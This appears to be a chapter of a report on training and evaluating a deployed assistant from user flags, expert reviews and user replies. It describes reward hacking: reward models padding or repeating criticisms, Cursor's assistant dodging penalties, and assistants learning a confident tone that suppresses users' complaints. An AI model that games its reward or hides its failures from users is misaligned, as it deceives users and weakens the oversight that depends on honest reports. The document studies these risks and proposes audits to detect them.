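A correct diagnosis keeps the operator from fixing the wrong thing. In 76% of cases where the assistant lacked a fact it needed, the documentation already contained the fact but the search had failed to find it, so writing another page would not have helped.

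To fill one real gap, on AI coding tools, staff wrote a new page and gave it directly to the assistant. The share of relevant facts in its answers rose from 7% to 20%, compared with 6% when it got an unrelated page of the same length. The 20% is an upper limit, because in normal use the search would have to find the page first. Jiang and colleagues had not yet added any such page to the live system. CataractBot's doctors did correct a live knowledge base, and they accepted more of the bot's answers afterwards.

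The Argonne team also used a fixed set of 288 real questions to test a new instruction meant to prevent needless clarifying questions. The next table compares the results with those from a fresh run of the unchanged system.

| | Claude Opus 4.8, unchanged | Claude Opus 4.8, new instruction | GPT-5.6, unchanged | GPT-5.6, new instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked a clarifying question | 128 | 101 | 68 | 37 |
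| Should have asked but didn't | 4 | 9 | 17 | 24 |

The instruction reduced needless questions, but it also made the assistant fail more often to ask necessary ones. Tests built only from users' complaints about needless questions would have shown the operator only the improvement. Each test case made from a flag therefore needs a counterpart in which the flagged behaviour would have been right.

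Using a fresh run for comparison also affected the measured effect. The same unchanged system with Claude had asked 145 clarifying questions in an earlier run. Compared with that run, the instruction would have appeared to remove 44 questions instead of 27.

### Training on what experts decide

Flags are an efficient way to choose what experts read. In the earlier monthly example, reviewers confirmed 58% of flags and found failures in 6% of unflagged answers, so they find about ten times as many failures in an hour spent on flags as in an hour spent on unflagged answers.

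Even so, flags may yield few usable training examples. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes an internal assistant that NVIDIA provides to more than 30,000 employees. The assistant received 495 thumbs-down ratings in three months. The team wanted to find questions that the software had sent to the wrong specialist component, such as a question about vacation days that went to the public holiday calendar. An AI judge identified 140 suspected cases, but only 32 were real. By these counts, 77% of the cases it identified were false positives, although the paper reports 77% as the judge's success rate.

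The team trained a much smaller model to route questions, using the 32 corrections and 729 other examples, apparently answers that users had rated thumbs-up. It matched the old model's accuracy of 96% in less than a third of the time. The test examples came from the same pool as the training examples, so the result is little evidence of how well the model handles questions nobody rated.

To improve another component, which rewords questions before searching, the team had a language model turn four examples into 5,000 synthetic ones. Accuracy on the synthetic test questions rose from 73.8% to 77.5%. With only four originals, one mistaken or unusual complaint could have influenced more than a thousand training examples.

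Training on an expert's preferences can also reward the wrong thing. In *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 40 support agents working with Airbnb customers annotated more than 5,000 cases by choosing between pairs of draft replies and recording whether they had used one. The table compares models trained on different selections of these choices. AI models scored helpfulness, and the citation score measures how much the trained model's cited sources overlapped with a person's.

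| Training data | Helpfulness | Citation score |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.694 | 0.123 |
| Replies that agents clearly preferred | 0.766 | 0.109 |
| Clearly preferred replies that agents also used | 0.718 | 0.137 |

Training on preferences alone made replies seem more helpful while their citations got worse. Agents were probably more careful about what they sent to a customer than about which of two drafts they liked. An operator that trains on experts' corrected answers should likewise choose the ones the experts sent to users.

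A further risk is that reward models can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that write a critique of two answers before naming the better one. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, 26% of its critiques did not match the flaws human annotators had described. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small specialised model. With only two options, a model can often guess correctly without finding the real flaw.

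The researchers therefore gave extra reward for critiques that matched the annotators' main points. Average accuracy across seven tests rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, which doesn't match its individual scores.)

The reward model then learned to exploit its own reward. When the score depended on how many of the human points it covered, the model piled up criticisms, which made it more likely to cover them all. The researchers switched to a score that also penalized irrelevant criticisms. After longer training, the model started repeating identical criticisms, so they had the software that compared critiques check for repetition.

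The operator should ask reviewers to write down why a flagged answer failed, since a reward model learns much less from a bare verdict. The operator also has to keep the reward model up to date. Wang and colleagues trained a helper model to predict the quality of critiques, and it became less accurate as training changed the critiques it had to judge. It stayed accurate only when they kept retraining it on the newest critiques, which another language model scored by comparing them with existing human critiques. A reward model trained on last year's flags could become unreliable in the same way once the assistant's answers change.

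### Learning from what users say next

Expert time is expensive, so some researchers train models directly on users' replies. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) searched public ChatGPT conversations for messages in which a user tried again and gave feedback. These made up 26.5% of user messages. They had a small Llama model rewrite the unsatisfactory answer using the feedback, then trained the model to prefer the rewrite.

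OpenAI's o3 model then compared the trained model's answers with the original ChatGPT ones. It chose the trained model's answer 52% of the time, up from 32.5% before training. But a model trained on rewrites made without the user's feedback reached 46.3%, so about 70% of the gain did not depend on that feedback.

The method also relies heavily on a reward model that discards poor rewrites. In a separate comparison, the gain was 23.4 points with this filtering and 2.5 without it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that AI judges often fail to recognise a correction that the model needed the user's help to make, so the filter may be discarding some of the most useful feedback.

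The results were also positive when the complaints were accurate. Jin and colleagues had simulated users point out the wrong step in each of 10,000 faulty solutions to maths problems, without correcting it. After training on the rewritten solutions, the model's average score on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users knew where each mistake was because human annotators had marked it, so the experiment resembles training on expert-confirmed flags more than on ordinary complaints. The researchers did not test rewrites made without the complaints, so it's unclear how much the complaints contributed.

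Kleine Buening and colleagues skip the rewriting. Their method calculates how likely the model was to write each word of its answer, then recalculates this with the user's next message in view:

signal for a word = log P(word, given the conversation and the next message) − log P(word, given the conversation)

Training makes an assistant less likely to produce words that received a negative signal. For example, a user asks whether water is wet and requests only "yes" or "no", but the assistant replies "YES, water is wet." The user complains, and the unnecessary words "water is wet" receive a negative signal.

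But a user who believes a wrong answer often moves on to something else. When the next message is unrelated, the signal is close to zero and occasionally slightly positive, so training either teaches the model nothing about the failure or reinforces it. About 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 conversations in the study's main collection had no second user message and so provided no signal. Some of those users had presumably given up.

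The paper shows that, under idealised assumptions, its method maximises the satisfaction of the person in the conversation, who may be satisfied with a false answer. It also warns that users' replies could reward evasive or misleading answers, and that the method can't tell harmless feedback from attempts to manipulate the model.

Such learning can also be fast. With simulated users who preferred a particular writing style, the trained model's answers beat the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges. A model might learn just as quickly which claims a user never questions.

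Cursor's coding assistant, which learned to dodge penalties, is the closest thing to a deployed example of rewarding an assistant for fewer complaints. Jackson and colleagues run each new version through coding tests before releasing it. An operator whose assistant gives advice about benefits or medicines would need expert review for a similar check.

### Adding answers that nobody flagged

Expert labels on flagged answers don't cover failures that users miss. In the monthly example, reviewers confirmed 700 flags while about 5,930 failures went unreported. The flagged failures are also likely to be the obvious ones. In the earlier example of obvious and subtle failures, the obvious ones made up 15% of all failures but 71% of flagged ones. Training on these flags would teach the assistant much more about replying in the right language than about getting doses right.

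The operator makes this worse if it treats unflagged answers as good examples, because about 6% of them are failures that users found convincing or didn't bother to report.

Adding answers from a random audit helps if the operator weights each one correctly. Suppose reviewers read every flagged answer and a random 1,000 of the 98,800 unflagged ones. Each flagged answer then counts once, and each audited unflagged answer has to count about 99 times because it represents that many answers. The next table applies this to an assistant that can give the same 100 wrong answers in either of two tones.

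| | Plain tone | Confident tone |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that users flag | 20 | 10 |
| Failures that nobody flags | 80 | 90 |
| Penalty from flags alone | 20 | 10 |
| Average penalty with weighted audit answers | 20 + 80 = 100 | 10 + 90 = 100 |

Including the audit answers in training removes the reward for sounding confident, but only if the auditors aren't swayed by the tone themselves. Experienced caseworkers often followed wrong suggestions on questions they could have answered alone, so auditors should check each claim against the source documents.

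The drawback is that the 60 failures in the audit sample would account for 89% of the total penalty, so the model could learn some accidental feature that they share. The operator could limit each audit answer to a weight of 10, but a confident tone would still reduce the penalty by about a third. Auditing more answers is a better solution but more expensive.

### Testing for flag suppression

An operator can test for suppression, as with any fall in flags, by auditing a random sample of answers before and after training. The next table gives the results these audits would show if flagged failures halved for an assistant that gives 100,000 answers a month. As before, it assumes that users also flag about 1% of good answers.

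| | Before training | After a real improvement | After flag suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 10,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures that users flag | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failures expected among 1,000 unflagged answers | 82 | 41 | 92 |
| Flag sensitivity, 95% range | 17% to 24% | 16% to 26% | 9% to 12% |

Sensitivity can also fall because the assistant has improved. Users of the earlier assistant flagged 500 of its 1,000 obvious failures and 200 of its 5,600 subtle ones, or about 11% overall. If training then fixes 800 of the obvious failures, users will flag about 300 of the remaining 5,800, and sensitivity will drop to 5% even though no remaining failure has become harder to notice. The operator should therefore compare sensitivity separately for each type of failure, because a fall in the share of wrong doses that users flag is much more worrying than a fall in the overall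 figure.

An experiment can hold the failures constant across the old and new models. The operator takes a set of questions with known wrong answers and has each model reword every answer. An expert checks that both versions still contain the error. Volunteers who have agreed to see some wrong answers then use the assistant with its normal flag button, and each is shown a randomly chosen version of each answer.

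If the true flag rates are 20% for the old style and 10% for the new one, about 200 views of wrong answers in each style give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The operator should plan for somewhat more, because several responses from one very alert volunteer aren't independent.

Volunteers should also see correct answers in both styles. If the new style reduces flags on wrong answers from 20% to 10% and flags on correct ones from 5% to 4%, users have become worse at telling them apart. After each session, volunteers should say which answers they thought were wrong. If they noticed as many errors as before but flagged fewer, the new style discourages reports, whereas if they noticed fewer, it makes errors harder to notice.

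Editing correct answers is one way to produce the errors, but an expert has to check every edit. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model make such edits, and people judged 92% of a sample of edited technical answers clearly wrong, but only 59% of a sample of edited creative writing.

People who know that some answers are wrong will read more carefully than usual, so the experiment can compare the two styles but can't measure flag sensitivity in normal use. Single answers also won't show whether an assistant talks people out of complaining, so some volunteers should be able to object and read its response before deciding whether to flag. The errors should concern invented situations, and the operator should correct every one before the volunteer leaves.

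### Keeping one channel out of training

These tests lose much of their value if the operator also trains on their results. The operator therefore needs at least one source of evidence about failures that never affects training.

A random audit is the best choice for the held-out channel, because that channel has to work even when users notice nothing. Setting aside the flags of a random tenth of users would not be enough. Those users see the same assistant as everyone else, so they too will flag less if it has learned to sound more convincing.

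An operator that also wants to train on audited answers can split them at random. With 1,000 a month, 500 could go to training and 500 to testing. All answers from one conversation should go to the same half, as Jiang and colleagues did with their expert-labelled cases, so that the model isn't tested on a conversation it has partly trained on.

The split leaves about 30 fewer expert-confirmed failures a month for training and raises the margin of error on the failure rate among unflagged answers from 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points. Restoring the original precision takes another 500 reviews, or 50 hours.

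The operator will also know about failures it has agreed not to train on. It should still send the affected users a correct answer. If a failure is dangerous, the operator should fix the cause at once and remove that case from the held-out set. The next monthly audit will supply new cases.

Developers can also make a held-out set less reliable without training on it. If they try a dozen versions and release the one with the lowest failure rate in the held-out audit, part of that version's advantage will be luck. They should choose between versions using other tests and run the held-out audit only on the chosen one. They should also decide beforehand what result would stop its release, so that good user reactions can't override a bad result as they overrode testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update.
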